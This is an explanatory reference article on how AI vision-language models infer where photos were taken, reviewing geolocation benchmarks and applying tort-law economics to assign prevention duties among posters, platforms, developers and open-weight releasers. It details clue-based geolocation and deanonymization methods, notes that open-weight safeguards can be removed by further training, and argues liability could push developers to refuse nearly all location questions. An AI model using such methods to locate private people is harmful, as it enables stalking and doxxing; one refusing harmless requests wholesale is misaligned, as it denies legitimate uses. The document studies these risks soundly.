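# Who should prevent AI from exposing people's locations: users, platforms, model developers and releasers of open weights

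## What is an inference-based harm, and which parties could prevent it?

An inference-based harm is harm that results when someone works out a private fact from shared material that doesn't state it. Location is the leading example. A photograph with no caption or map tag can still show a street sign, a roofline or a kind of tree, and AI models that accept images can combine such clues to identify a place, sometimes an exact address, which a stranger could then visit. Users, platforms, model developers and releasers of open weights might each be able to prevent the harm, but they control different things.

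*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a selfie that shows off a new haircut. Suppose a woman takes one on her front step, and her phone saves the time and GPS coordinates in the image file. She posts the picture without telling anyone where she lives, and the platform removes the hidden data before anyone else sees it. A stranger saves a copy, uploads it to an AI model and asks where it was taken. The model can use the house number over her shoulder and the style of the porch, and on some services it can also zoom in and search the web. It returns an address or a few candidates. The stranger compares them with street-level imagery and drives to her house.

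People did this by hand before AI could. In September 2019 a man attacked the Japanese pop singer Ena Matsuoka as she entered her apartment building. According to Ryall, in *Japanese sex pest jailed for stalking pop idol Ena Matsuoka*, he had enlarged her photos until he could make out the scenery reflected in her eyes, matched it against Google Street View to find her nearest railway station, and followed her from there after a concert. A court sentenced him to 30 months in prison. He needed a motive and a great deal of patience, and it is the patience that a model makes unnecessary. (Not yet in every case: Luo and colleagues staged photos with similar reflections, in car bodies and glass, and the models of 2025 did worse on those than on anything else in the test.)

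### Disclosed, leaked and inferred facts

The GPS coordinates in the woman's file are a disclosed fact. They are stored in the file's EXIF metadata, and anyone who has the original file can read them without any reasoning. Deleting them stops other users from reading them, but the platform may still have them. *Mission: Impossible* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram strip metadata from uploaded images but keep it in their own databases, where an intruder could find it.

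Unlike an inference, a leak from training data reproduces a passage that the language model memorised. This can happen when a prompt matches the passage, so if somebody's address was in the training data, it may come out again. A developer can reduce this risk by cleaning the data. The risk is also limited because, as Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Beyond Memorization*, a model can only repeat what its training data contained.

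Inference has no such limit, because it works on whatever the asker supplies, including a photo taken that morning. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photo of a dormitory room with nobody visible in it. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, recognised the logo of the Green Bay Packers football team on the wall and concluded that the occupant was probably from Wisconsin. Removing location tags or personal records would not prevent this inference, because it relies on the logo in the picture and on knowledge of where the Packers play, which nobody would want to remove from a model. The conclusion is also only probable, since the Packers have fans in other states, and a wrong inference about an address can send a stranger to somebody else's home.

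### The models and their refusals

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers either attach an image encoder to an existing language model or train a model on images and text together. Either way, a single network processes the picture and the question as sequences of numbers, so it can apply facts learned from text to details in the picture. Older geolocation systems were narrower. Many divided the Earth's surface into cells and learned to assign each photo to one, as *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) recounts. A vision-language model can explain its guess, answer follow-up questions and re-examine the photo. In one of Tömekçe and colleagues' examples, GPT-4V could not read a sheet of paper in a photo of a kitchen, but it returned the coordinates of a box around the sheet. When that area was cropped and enlarged, the model identified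 a tax filing to the state of Colorado.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Every question to a closed model passes through the developer's servers, where the developer can log it, block it or shut the user's account, but questions to an open-weight model can stay on the user's own computer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, stress that nobody can recall the weights after release and that users can get round the built-in safeguards, for instance by training the model a little further. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (the large general-purpose kind) in 2025.

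A refusal is a model's trained behaviour of declining a request or answering less precisely than it could. Developers often add this behaviour in a separate stage of training, and the model keeps its underlying abilities. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale with three levels: no answer, or one too broad to name even the country; the country or city; and a named site, address or coordinate. The right level depends on the picture, since the same question can deserve an exact answer for a public landmark and a vague one for a private house. An answer more precise than the context warrants is an over-disclosure, and a less precise one is an under-disclosure.

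The scale comes from *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026). Contextual integrity is Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Yang and colleagues had people label 1,200 real photos with the level of location detail a model should give. Two annotators separately labelled a sample of 200, and their agreement was good (0.83 on a measure where 1 is perfect). They were following the researchers' written guidelines, which set "no location" as the default for photos of children and of politically sensitive events. Their agreement is therefore evidence that people can apply such a rule consistently, but not that the public would choose it.

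### Who handles the photo

| Party | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Poster | What is in the frame, whether and when to post, who may see it | Copies that others make; photos that others post |
| Platform | Metadata, default audience, bulk copying from its site | Copies that have already left the site |
| Developer of a closed model | Training, refusals, who may hold an account | Other companies' models |
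| Releaser of open weights | What the model can do at release, and whether to release it | Nearly everything after the download |
| Host of an open-weight model | Access, logs and filters on its own servers | People who run the same model at home |
| Seller of a specialised location tool | Who may buy, and which reference images the tool searches | General-purpose models with similar abilities |
| Asker | Whether to ask, and what to do with the answer | |

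A person who asks an AI to work out someone's location could prevent the harm by not asking. A stalker can't be relied on to do that, so attention turns to the other parties that could prevent it.

Companies that sell specialised location tools are easy to overlook among the parties that could prevent harm. *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, 2026) describes Raven, a tool from Graylark Technologies that lets police find a specific home from one photo of a room, apparently by drawing on data from the rental site Airbnb and the property site Zillow. The Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade sheriff's office have both bought access. Raven blurs the line between disclosure and inference. A tenant who posts a picture of her sofa reveals no address, but an estate agent may have published the same room, with the address, before she moved in. She can't undo that listing by being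 careful, but the seller can choose its customers. Raven used to be called GeoSpy, and Graylark restricted it to "qualified" entities after the news site 404 Media exposed how easily people could use it, according to Deepfake Watch. A company can impose such a restriction quickly if it runs the tool on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights.

### The poster, the subject and the asker

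Discussions of AI safety often assign some responsibility to "the end user", but here the term covers two people who want opposite things. The poster shares a photo and usually wants the location to stay vague. The asker gives the photo to a model to find out the location. Advising "users" to be careful reaches the poster but does nothing about the asker, and a model's terms of service apply only to the asker.

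The subject, the person whom a photo exposes, may not be the person who posted it. Liu and colleagues imagine a human rights activist at a confidential meeting in a remote area, where somebody else posts a picture that reveals the venue. The activist could have prevented this only by forbidding cameras. Bystanders are in the same position, and so are children whose parents post photos of them. In Yang and colleagues' 1,200 photos, background bystanders account for 30.8% of the images and people who happen to be in the foreground for another 30.3%, compared with 15.0% for selfies and posed portraits. Yang and colleagues chose photos with sensitive content, so these shares do not describe social media in general, but they suggest that posters who protect only themselves can solve little of the problem.

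Luo and colleagues distinguish individual risk, where a photo ties an identifiable person to a place at one moment, from household risk, where a photo reveals the location of a private home, whether or not anyone is visible. They rate household risk as more serious because it lasts. A home address usually stays accurate much longer than a person's location at a café, and revealing it exposes everyone who lives there.

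Sometimes one person has all three roles, as when someone looks through their old holiday photos and asks a model which village one of them shows. Nobody's privacy is at stake in that case. But a stranger who had saved the photo could send the model the same image and question. Unless the asker says more, which may or may not be true, the model has only the image to judge by.

### The harms, and the uses that restrictions would cost

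Stalking is the gravest of the harms. *Hiding in Plain Sight* identifies home addresses and daily routines as the facts that expose people to stalking and physical intrusion. Komando (2026) reports in *On social media, he saw a woman he’d never met* that two men were arrested within two weeks, in two US states, accused of tracking down women they had only seen online. Those cases are evidence that some people have the motive, but they don't establish that AI was the means, and AI was not the means in Matsuoka's case.

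Doxxing is the publication of someone's address or identity against their will, and a single correct inference is enough to make it possible. Profiling needs more material. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) describes how signals from several images add up to a detailed picture of a person, and *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tests inferences about health and psychological traits from sets of photos that may not be revealing individually. Fraud is more speculative. ABC7 Chicago's *AI scammers may use vacation photos to expose travelers' locations, experts warn* (2026) reports a warning from McAfee, which sells security software and so has a commercial interest in the concern. The risk is still plausible, because a fake message about a hotel booking convinces more people if the sender knows which town they are in.

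At protests, the party trying to locate people may be a government. A photo that places a recognisable face at a demonstration can bring reprisals, and Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* adds that the possibility alone may discourage people from speaking or assembling. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has also warned that police could use a tool like GeoSpy to gather evidence on people whom nobody suspects of a crime.

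The technology also has uses that most people would want to keep. Privacy International, a critic of the technology, grants that it may help investigative journalists establish where a photo or video really comes from. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* lists disaster response, navigation and geography teaching. Police can use it to find a crime scene, and people can use it to identify where their holiday photos were taken. A blanket restriction would block some of these uses because the valuable cases often look like the dangerous ones. For example, a rescue team wants the exact address of a flooded house with people at the window, but a rule that protects private homes and visible faces would prevent a model from giving it.

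### Text as well as photos

Written posts can reveal location, age or occupation in the same way. Staab and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 inferred a commuter's city from a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. A sentence like that has no GPS tag to remove, and the clues in an account accumulate over years.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) moved from inferring people's attributes to identifying them by name. They took 338 users of the Hacker News forum who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each user had written. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. The researchers caution that people who once linked to their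 real identity are easier to find than most pseudonymous writers. The agent relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also have noticed, but it cost between one and four dollars per profile.

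## How precisely can AI tell where a photo was taken?

In tests published in 2026, general-purpose models placed up to about a quarter of ordinary outdoor photos within a kilometre of the right spot, and up to about 60% within 25 km. They usually got the country right. Accuracy depends heavily on what the photo shows. A model can identify the street from a legible shop sign but may not be able to identify even the region from a bare country road.

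### From clues to a place

A vision-language model picks out details in a photo, links them to places where they occur, and narrows the possibilities. Luo and colleagues had three people read the reasoning that models wrote before guessing, and the readers found this pattern in 98% of the samples. The researchers then sorted the clues behind 596 guesses that named the right metropolitan area into 102 categories. Among the most common were architecture, regional style, vegetation and lighting, along with things few people would think to hide before posting a photo, such as number plates, parking signs and bins.

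Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, turned this pattern into a fixed procedure called GeoTrace. The model first lists the clues without naming a place. It then chooses a country, a state, a city, a neighbourhood and a street, in that order, searching the web to check each step. In one example, a photo taken from above showed a Sephora shop, a Blue Nile shop, a faint sign for a venue called Pinstripes, and red kerbs. None of the three businesses would identify the place alone, but the model found a development in Austin, Texas, that has all of them. It also suggested which apartment building the photo was taken from.

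Some clues narrow the search to a region and others to a street. Among the photos GeoTrace placed within 1 km, it cited signs in 69% and small street fixtures in 66%. For photos it placed only roughly, it relied on the type of environment (80%), the plants (75%) and the climate (75%).

These counts are based on what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they reached their answers, so Luo and colleagues also covered up clues to see what changed. OpenAI's o3 model identified a church in Suzhou, China, from a photo that included its stainless-steel cross. After the researchers hid the cross, o3 could name only the city, which it worked out from the skyline and a wide body of water. On other photos, hiding one clue made little difference because the remaining ones were enough.

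### What zooming and searching add

Zooming makes small text legible, a web search can turn a shop's name into an address, and a reverse image search finds other pictures of the same scene. These tools help mostly at close range. When Shi and colleagues simply asked GPT-5-mini for the location, it placed 7.6% of photos within 1 km. Web search raised that to 11.1%, and the full GeoTrace procedure raised it to 17.0%. Web search alone did not improve accuracy at 25 km (37.5%, against 39.2% without it).

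Luo and colleagues found a larger effect with o3 on 50 Google Street View pictures from across the United States. With tools, the median error fell from 6.4 km to 1.1 km, and the share of guesses within about 560 metres rose from 16% (8 pictures) to 34% (17 pictures). With so few pictures, the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

Tools can also mislead a model. *REVERSE* (2026) describes a model that crops the wrong part of a photo, submits it to an image search and names the wrong location based on the results.

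In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that estimates how hard a photo will be to locate, chooses tools accordingly, checks whether its answer is complete, and tries another tool if it isn't. They tested it on 1,000 Flickr photos, with o3 as the underlying model. On difficult photos, the agent named the right country 40.1% of the time, compared with 35.5% for o3 alone, and the right city 11.7% of the time, compared with 9.7%. On moderately hard photos, it did slightly worse than o3 alone.

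The agent also answered "unknown" for 22.6% of the difficult photos, down from 45.8%. The share it answered therefore rose by 23 points, but the share for which it named the correct country rose by less than 5, so most of the additional answers were probably wrong.

### DoxBench: staged photos of homes and people

The photos in DoxBench, a benchmark by Luo and colleagues, are the closest to those that put people at risk. The researchers took 500 pictures with iPhones in six Californian areas: San Francisco, San Jose, Sacramento, Los Angeles, Irvine and San Diego. They shot some from a car and others on foot, and they posed in more than 100 staged scenes with features such as house numbers and number plates in view. The phones' GPS data gave the correct locations.

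Each model received a photo, the question "Where is it?" and instructions to return an address in a fixed format. For comparison, the researchers recruited 268 lay people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They defined a lay person as someone who can search the internet but has less than six months' experience working out where photos were taken.

The main score is the share of photos for which the guess fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true location. California's consumer privacy law uses that distance to define "precise geolocation". A circle with that radius covers about one square kilometre.

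| Who guessed | Share within 1,850 feet | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 6.0% | 37.2 km |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, open-weight) | 7.5% | 30.9 km |
| o3 without tools (OpenAI) | 14.7% | 5.5 km |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 17.4% | 4.4 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 19.7% | 4.6 km |

The medians somewhat overstate the models' accuracy because they exclude outlying errors and cover only the photos that received a usable address (78% for GPT-5, against 99% for the lay people). The shares in the middle column count every photo. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached 22% when allowed three guesses instead of one.

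Photos of homes were harder to locate than photos of people in public places. On average, the share of photos located to within 1,850 feet was 11 percentage points lower when they showed a private home with no identifiable person, and about 3 points lower still when they showed both a home and a person. This is somewhat reassuring, because a home address is more dangerous to reveal than a public place.

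The lay people don't represent a stalker well, because someone doing a small paid task has little reason to spend an evening on one photo. The man who attacked Ena Matsuoka kept searching until he found her station. DoxBench is good evidence that a model can save a casual searcher a lot of work, but it doesn't show whether a model beats a determined human searcher.

### Why another study reports 61%

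*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, by Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, gives a much higher figure. They tested 25 models on four image sets. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 61% of the photos in one set within 1 km of where they were taken. That set, GPTGeoChat, consists of 1,000 images chosen to resemble social media posts.

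The same model placed only 23% of the photos in one Flickr set and 19% in another within 1 km of where they were taken. It did far worse on generic street views from around the world, placing 11.6% within 100 km.

GPT-4.1 was also tested on DoxBench, where it placed 13.8% of the photos within 564 metres. The content of the photos probably explains more of the gap than the difference between a 564-metre radius and a 1 km one, which is unlikely to account for a gap that large. About 85% of the GPTGeoChat images contain text, and a readable sign often identifies the street. The 61% figure may therefore be a fair guide for a photo taken outside a café with its name in view, but the DoxBench figure is the better guide for one taken in a front garden.

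### Results for the models of 2026

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. For the closest thing to an update on everyday photos, Shi and colleagues collected 525 outdoor pictures from around the world and removed famous landmarks and anything else that directly revealed the location. Using GeoTrace, Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of them within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km, with a median error of 9.2 km. Locating each photo cost less than 20 cents.

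*Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a limit of 500 metres, slightly stricter than California's. Its 2,524 street-level photos came from places where users of the app Foursquare had checked in. GPT-5.5 placed 5.3% of them within the limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.1% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 14.9%. An agent that used Gemini 3.0 Flash and checked its guesses against web searches and map data reached 16.9%. On an older set of Flickr photos, GPT-5.5 beat that agent, 19.2% to 15.9%, so a ranking from one set of photos may not hold for another.

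None of these scores is clearly better than what Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved on DoxBench in 2025. The photos differ too much to conclude that progress has stalled, but the scores suggest that locating most photos to within half a kilometre is still hard.

Models now beat ordinary people by a wide margin over longer distances. In *GeoAgent* (2026), where models moved around in street-level imagery before guessing, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human reference group.

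Expert players still locate photos more precisely than AI models. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models with finalists from the world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a spot in Google Street View and mark it on a map. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, which corresponds to an error of about 207 km. The better finalist in each round averaged 4,770, which corresponds to about 70 km. The conditions were not equal, since the finalists had one minute per round and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

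Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher (4,646) when it could turn and zoom but not move along the street. It also kept 98% of its score when the researchers removed the top or bottom half of every view. Both results are relevant to photos, which have one viewpoint and a limited frame.

Models still struggle to narrow a location from city to street. When Mao and colleagues asked for a place name instead of coordinates, the five strongest models named the right country in 82–89% of cases but the right street in only 27–45%. The second range is rough because only 11 questions asked for a street. The models had no web access in these tests. In a separate run on the coordinate tasks, web search helped 7 of 13 models on the championship rounds and only 4 of 13 on the other locations. With web search, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on all 42 championship rounds because it used up its steps on searching.

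### Do the scores hold for a stranger's photo?

A benchmark can overstate how accurately a system would locate a photo by someone whose pictures it has never seen. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied one reason, which they call photographer leakage. Specialised location systems train on large collections of photos with known locations, or search those collections for similar pictures. If the collection includes other photos by the person who took the test photo, the system can get the right answer by matching the camera, the style or the trip, without recognising the place.

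This overlap is common. In OSV-5M, a benchmark of street views, 98% of the test images came from photographers who also appeared in the accompanying collection. In YFCC4k, a benchmark of Flickr photos, 75% did.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the test photographers' photos from the collections, and made control collections of the same size by removing photos at random. On YFCC4k, the specialised system GeoRanker placed 25.1% of photos within 1 km with the control collection and 12.1% without the photographers' photos. On OSV-5M, the system PLONK named the right country for 73% of images with the control and 47% without those photos. A specialised system's score can therefore be about twice what it would achieve on photos by someone whose other pictures are not in its collection.

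*Pinpoint* (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its specialised system beats all earlier ones on three benchmarks, but the results should be treated with caution because two of those benchmarks are YFCC4k and OSV-5M.

General-purpose models don't search these collections, so their scores stayed the same. On YFCC4k, Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 24.3% of photos within 1 km and GPT-6.1-Sol placed 17.2%. Once the leakage was gone, the two models rose from third and fifth place to first and second.

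The two models could still have seen the Flickr photos during training. To check whether they had memorised the coordinates, the researchers counted how often the models' guesses fell within 10 metres of the true location. This happened for about 0.5% of photos, compared with 14% for a specialised system whose collection contained some of the test images. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain much of the score, but the check can't rule out that the models benefited from seeing other pictures by the same photographers.

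The street views have another flaw, which does affect general-purpose models. Of the 5,000 OSV-5M images in the comparison, 274 had GPS coordinates printed on the picture. Gemini-3.8-Flash placed about 348 of the 5,000 within 1 km. If it read the coordinates on all 274, it located fewer than 2% of the other images that precisely. Results from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, fit this explanation. It placed 4.4% of the images within 1 km but only 4.9% within 25 km, as if it read the printed coordinates and could rarely locate the other images even roughly. Generic street views thus remain very hard to locate precisely, even for models from late 2026.

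### One photo and a whole account

A guess accurate to within 1 km leaves an area of about three square kilometres to search, which in a city can contain thousands of homes. On the Flickr photos, Gemini-3.8-Flash came within 100 metres 7.5% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 5.7% of the time. On DoxBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right census block, roughly a street-level area, for 8.4% of photos when it had three guesses. For most single photos, the person asking gets a neighbourhood at best. To find the address, they would have to search street-level imagery without knowing whether the neighbourhood was right.

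These figures also come mostly from outdoor photos. Shi and colleagues used only outdoor photos, and Luo and colleagues left out the interiors of private homes for legal and ethical reasons. The results are therefore little evidence of how precisely AI can locate a photo of somebody's kitchen.

An account with hundreds of photos can reveal more than a single photo. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of placing any one photo within 1 km. If the chances were independent, the probability of placing at least one photo that closely would be 89% with ten photos and almost 100% with fifty. They are not independent, since twenty pictures of the same hedge reveal little more than one. But if separate guesses keep landing in the same neighbourhood, the user has good reason to believe them, and a place that keeps coming up is likely to be the account holder's home or workplace.

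*Hiding in Plain Sight* includes instructions for a model to combine evidence this way. The model receives several analyses, gives more weight to observations that recur across them, and returns a single location. The benchmarks described above score each photo or starting point separately, so they don't show how much accuracy would improve with evidence from a whole account.

Photographer leakage, where a photo is located by matching it to another by the same photographer, is a flaw in a benchmark but may help someone investigating one person. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues looked at 568 Flickr photos whose closest match in the collection was another picture by the same photographer. Copying the location of that match put 78% of them within 1 km. When the researchers allowed only matches from other photographers, the share fell to 5%. If a person once published a holiday album or pictures of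 their neighbourhood with locations attached, those could help a stranger place newer photos that have no location data.

### Inference from text, and linking accounts to people

In a 2023 study by Staab and colleagues using real Reddit profiles, the best model, GPT-4, correctly guessed attributes such as location, income and sex on its first try about 85% of the time. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4.

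Text and photos together can narrow down a location better than either can alone. A complaint about a local traffic rule may reveal the city but not the street. Knowing the city then makes it much easier to place a photo of a corner shop, which may be hard to place otherwise. DoxBench doesn't measure this effect because Luo and colleagues gave the models only the photo, but they note that background information about the person would make the leak worse.

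The best recent evidence on linking accounts to people is still the Hacker News test by Lermen and colleagues, in which the agent correctly named about two-thirds of the users. They also studied finding a known person's pseudonymous account and linking one person's pseudonymous accounts across platforms or over time. Their method works on ordinary unstructured writing.

Linking a person's accounts can provide more clues to their location. Someone might post photos under their own name and complain about their commute under a pseudonym, and neither account alone may be enough to find their home. A stranger who links the two can use the commute to narrow down the city and the photos to look for the street.

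## By what rule should a duty to prevent harm be assigned?

Economists who study accidents would assign the duty to whoever can prevent the harm with the least total burden, including everything people lose through the precaution. Rights theorists object that a victim sometimes owes no one a duty to protect herself, even when she could do so with less burden than anyone else.

### Harm in both directions

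*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argues that the task is to avoid the more serious harm. In one of its examples, the noise and vibration of a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor at his work. Most people would say that the confectioner harmed the doctor and ask how to restrain him, but Coase points out that stopping the machinery would harm the confectioner.

Location inference has the same structure. If a model answers every question, a stranger may find the woman who posted a photo of her new haircut. If it refuses, someone with an old holiday photo won't learn the name of the village, and a rescue team may not get an address it needs.

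Coase then asked what difference the law makes. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it costs him $3 in lost income. In both cases he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. The law affects which of them is richer, but not the size of the herd.

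This result holds only if bargaining costs nothing, and Coase stressed that it is often expensive, especially when a nuisance such as smoke affects many people. The woman with the haircut can't bargain with a stranger she has never heard of, and millions of people can't negotiate with every AI company over a risk that is tiny for most of them. Whoever bears the burden first will therefore probably keep it, even if someone else could prevent the harm for less. Coase still did not conclude that governments should always step in, because regulation has costs too, general rules catch cases they don't fit, and doing nothing is sometimes cheapest.

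### The least-cost avoider and the Hand formula

If bargaining won't move the burden to the right party, the law should try to put it there from the start. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) proposed placing the costs of accidents or pollution on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can avoid them most cheaply. When nobody knows which party that is, they would choose the one that can most easily correct a mistake in the assignment by getting the least-cost avoider to act. For photos, that points towards companies, because a platform and an AI developer can contract with each other and both already have terms of service with their users, whereas the people who appear in photos have no practical way to negotiate as a group.

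The least-cost avoider still needs to know how much to do. The best-known test comes from Hand (1947), the judgment in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a row of barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted their ropes. One, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

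Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the injury (P) multiplied by its gravity (L):

B < P × L

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so an accident was likely enough that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. It could still recover all the damage from the collision, which an attendant could not have prevented. Hand was thus applying the formula to a party claiming for its own loss. He also limited what the formula could require, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

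When a precaution has several parts, the formula can mislead unless the cost of each added part is compared with the loss that part prevents. Suppose someone faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50,000 harm, an expected loss of $50. A first measure costs $10 and cuts the chance to 1 in 5,000, which saves $40. A second costs another $15 and cuts it to 1 in 10,000, which saves only $5 more. Together they cost $25, well under the $50 expected loss, so they seem to pass the test even though the second measure costs $10 more than it saves.

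### Why several parties may owe some care

The idea of a single least-cost avoider depends on an assumption that Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, makes explicit: either party could prevent the accident entirely by acting alone. If that is true, only the cheaper one should act. More often, each party can only make the accident less likely. The aim is then to minimise

x + y + p(x, y) × h

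where x is what the injurer spends on care, y is what the victim spends, p is the probability of an accident given both, and h is the harm. The total is often lowest when both spend something.

Precautions against location inference are mostly partial in this way. Deleting the GPS coordinates, for instance, leaves the house number in the picture.

Courts can give both injurers and victims a reason to take care. In Shavell's model, victims would have no reason to take care if injurers always had to compensate them in full. The defence of contributory negligence corrects this by denying compensation to a victim who took less care than the law requires. Under comparative negligence, a careless injurer and a careless victim share the loss.

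These rules are better at getting people to take care than at controlling how often they do something risky. An AI developer that meets the required standard of care pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it has no financial reason to consider that harm when deciding how widely to offer the feature. Shavell reports that no liability rule based only on the two sides' levels of care can lead both sides to choose the right level of care and the right amount of activity.

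Shared responsibility also gives each party a reason to wait for the others. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, describe two bystanders on opposite banks of a river in which someone is drowning. Either could attempt the rescue, but neither knows who could do it more easily. If courts impose liability only after an accident, whoever takes care pays the whole cost but lowers the expected liability of both, so each does too little. Fines for breaking a rule of conduct avoid this problem because each party pays for its own breach whether or not an accident follows. They acknowledge that they are comparing liability with an ideal regulator that industry has not captured.

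The same thing could happen with photos. A platform may assume that AI models will refuse to locate people, while AI developers assume that users and platforms have already removed anything sensitive. A rule that assigns each party a task in advance would make this less likely.

### When the wrongdoer cannot be found or cannot pay

A stalker is the least-cost avoider because he can prevent the harm for free by leaving his victim alone. But the threat of damages works only on people who have money and expect a court to find them. According to *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a person with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. People in this position take too little care and do risky things too often. In Shavell's model of strict liability, those with very few assets take no care.

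Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that being hard to find is a separate problem from being unable to pay. The two compound each other. If the man with $30,000 also has only a 1 in 10 chance of being caught, he expects to pay $3,000 for a $100,000 harm. They also call for different remedies, since an AI company's logs might help the police find him but wouldn't help him pay. Prison deters some people who have no money, but it did not deter the man later sentenced for attacking Ena Matsuoka.

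The usual legal response is to hold someone else liable as well. Employers are liable for some of what their employees do, and bars are sometimes liable when drunk customers injure people on the road. In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, Lichtman and Posner (2004) argued for extending this liability to internet providers whose customers spread computer viruses. Virus writers are hard to trace and can seldom pay for the damage, while providers control the connection through which a virus spreads.

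Critics feared that liable providers would drop any customer who looked risky, because each subscription earns them little. Lichtman and Posner replied that many businesses create benefits they can't charge for. A busy restaurant brings customers to the shops next door, but nobody would exempt it from the health code for that. If the lost benefits matter, they argued, the government can subsidise them. This answer is less convincing for location inference. A developer earns perhaps a few cents from naming a holiday village, but could face a large claim if the photo turns out to show somebody's home. Refusing nearly everything would be safer for the developer, and it is hard to see how a subsidy could be aimed at the harmless answers.

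Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that economics does not justify the broad legal immunity platforms enjoy in the United States. Many of the people who misuse platforms can't pay for the harm they do, platforms make money from engagement, and automated monitoring is now feasible. Many victims are also outside the platform's network, so the platform loses no business by harming them.

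That last point applies even more strongly to AI developers. Customers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives the manufacturer a reason to make it safer. The woman in the photo can't exert that pressure, because the developer's customer is the man asking where she lives.

### A formula for comparing the parties

To compare parties, it helps to estimate how much harm each could prevent. The following formula is this reference's own illustration and not an established measure:

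**Harm prevented = attempts × harm per success × share passing through the party × share it stops × (1 − substitution rate)**

Most attempts fail, so "attempts" here means only those that would succeed if nobody intervened. If a model locates one photo in five closely enough to be dangerous, 50,000 questions from would-be stalkers count as 10,000 attempts. The substitution rate is the share of blocked askers who get the same answer another way. It matters because a refusal prevents nothing if the asker gets the address from another app. Shavell describes a similar rule of causation, under which a negligent surgeon is not liable for the death of a patient who would have died anyway.

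Suppose that there are 10,000 attempts and that each success causes $1,000 of harm on average, for a total of $10 million. A developer's model handles 80% of the attempts, which account for $8 million. It refuses half of those, or $4 million. One in five of the people it refuses finds the answer elsewhere, so the refusals prevent $3.2 million of harm. (All these numbers are invented.)

The developer's cost has to include the value of the legitimate uses its safeguard blocks. Suppose it spends $200,000 building and running the safeguard, which also turns away 400,000 harmless questions, each worth $2 to the person asking. The total cost is then $1 million, and the safeguard is worth having. If each question were worth $8, the total cost would be $3.4 million and the safeguard would do more harm than good.

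A platform could also adopt a measure that costs $300,000. It reaches 60% of the attempts, stops a fifth of those, and has a substitution rate of 10%. On its own, it would prevent about $1.1 million of harm. If the developer has already prevented $3.2 million and the two measures work independently, the platform's measure would prevent about $730,000 of the remaining harm. That is more than it costs, so both parties should act, even though the developer prevents much more.

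The $3.2 million estimate assumes that people who try a second model after a refusal do as much harm on average as those who give up. They are probably more determined, and may be more dangerous. If the fifth who persist were responsible for half the harm, the developer's refusals would prevent only $2 million. With a substitution rate close to 100%, refusals would prevent almost no harm however reliable they were, which is why open-weight models matter so much to the answer.

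### Least-cost reasoning about AI supply chains

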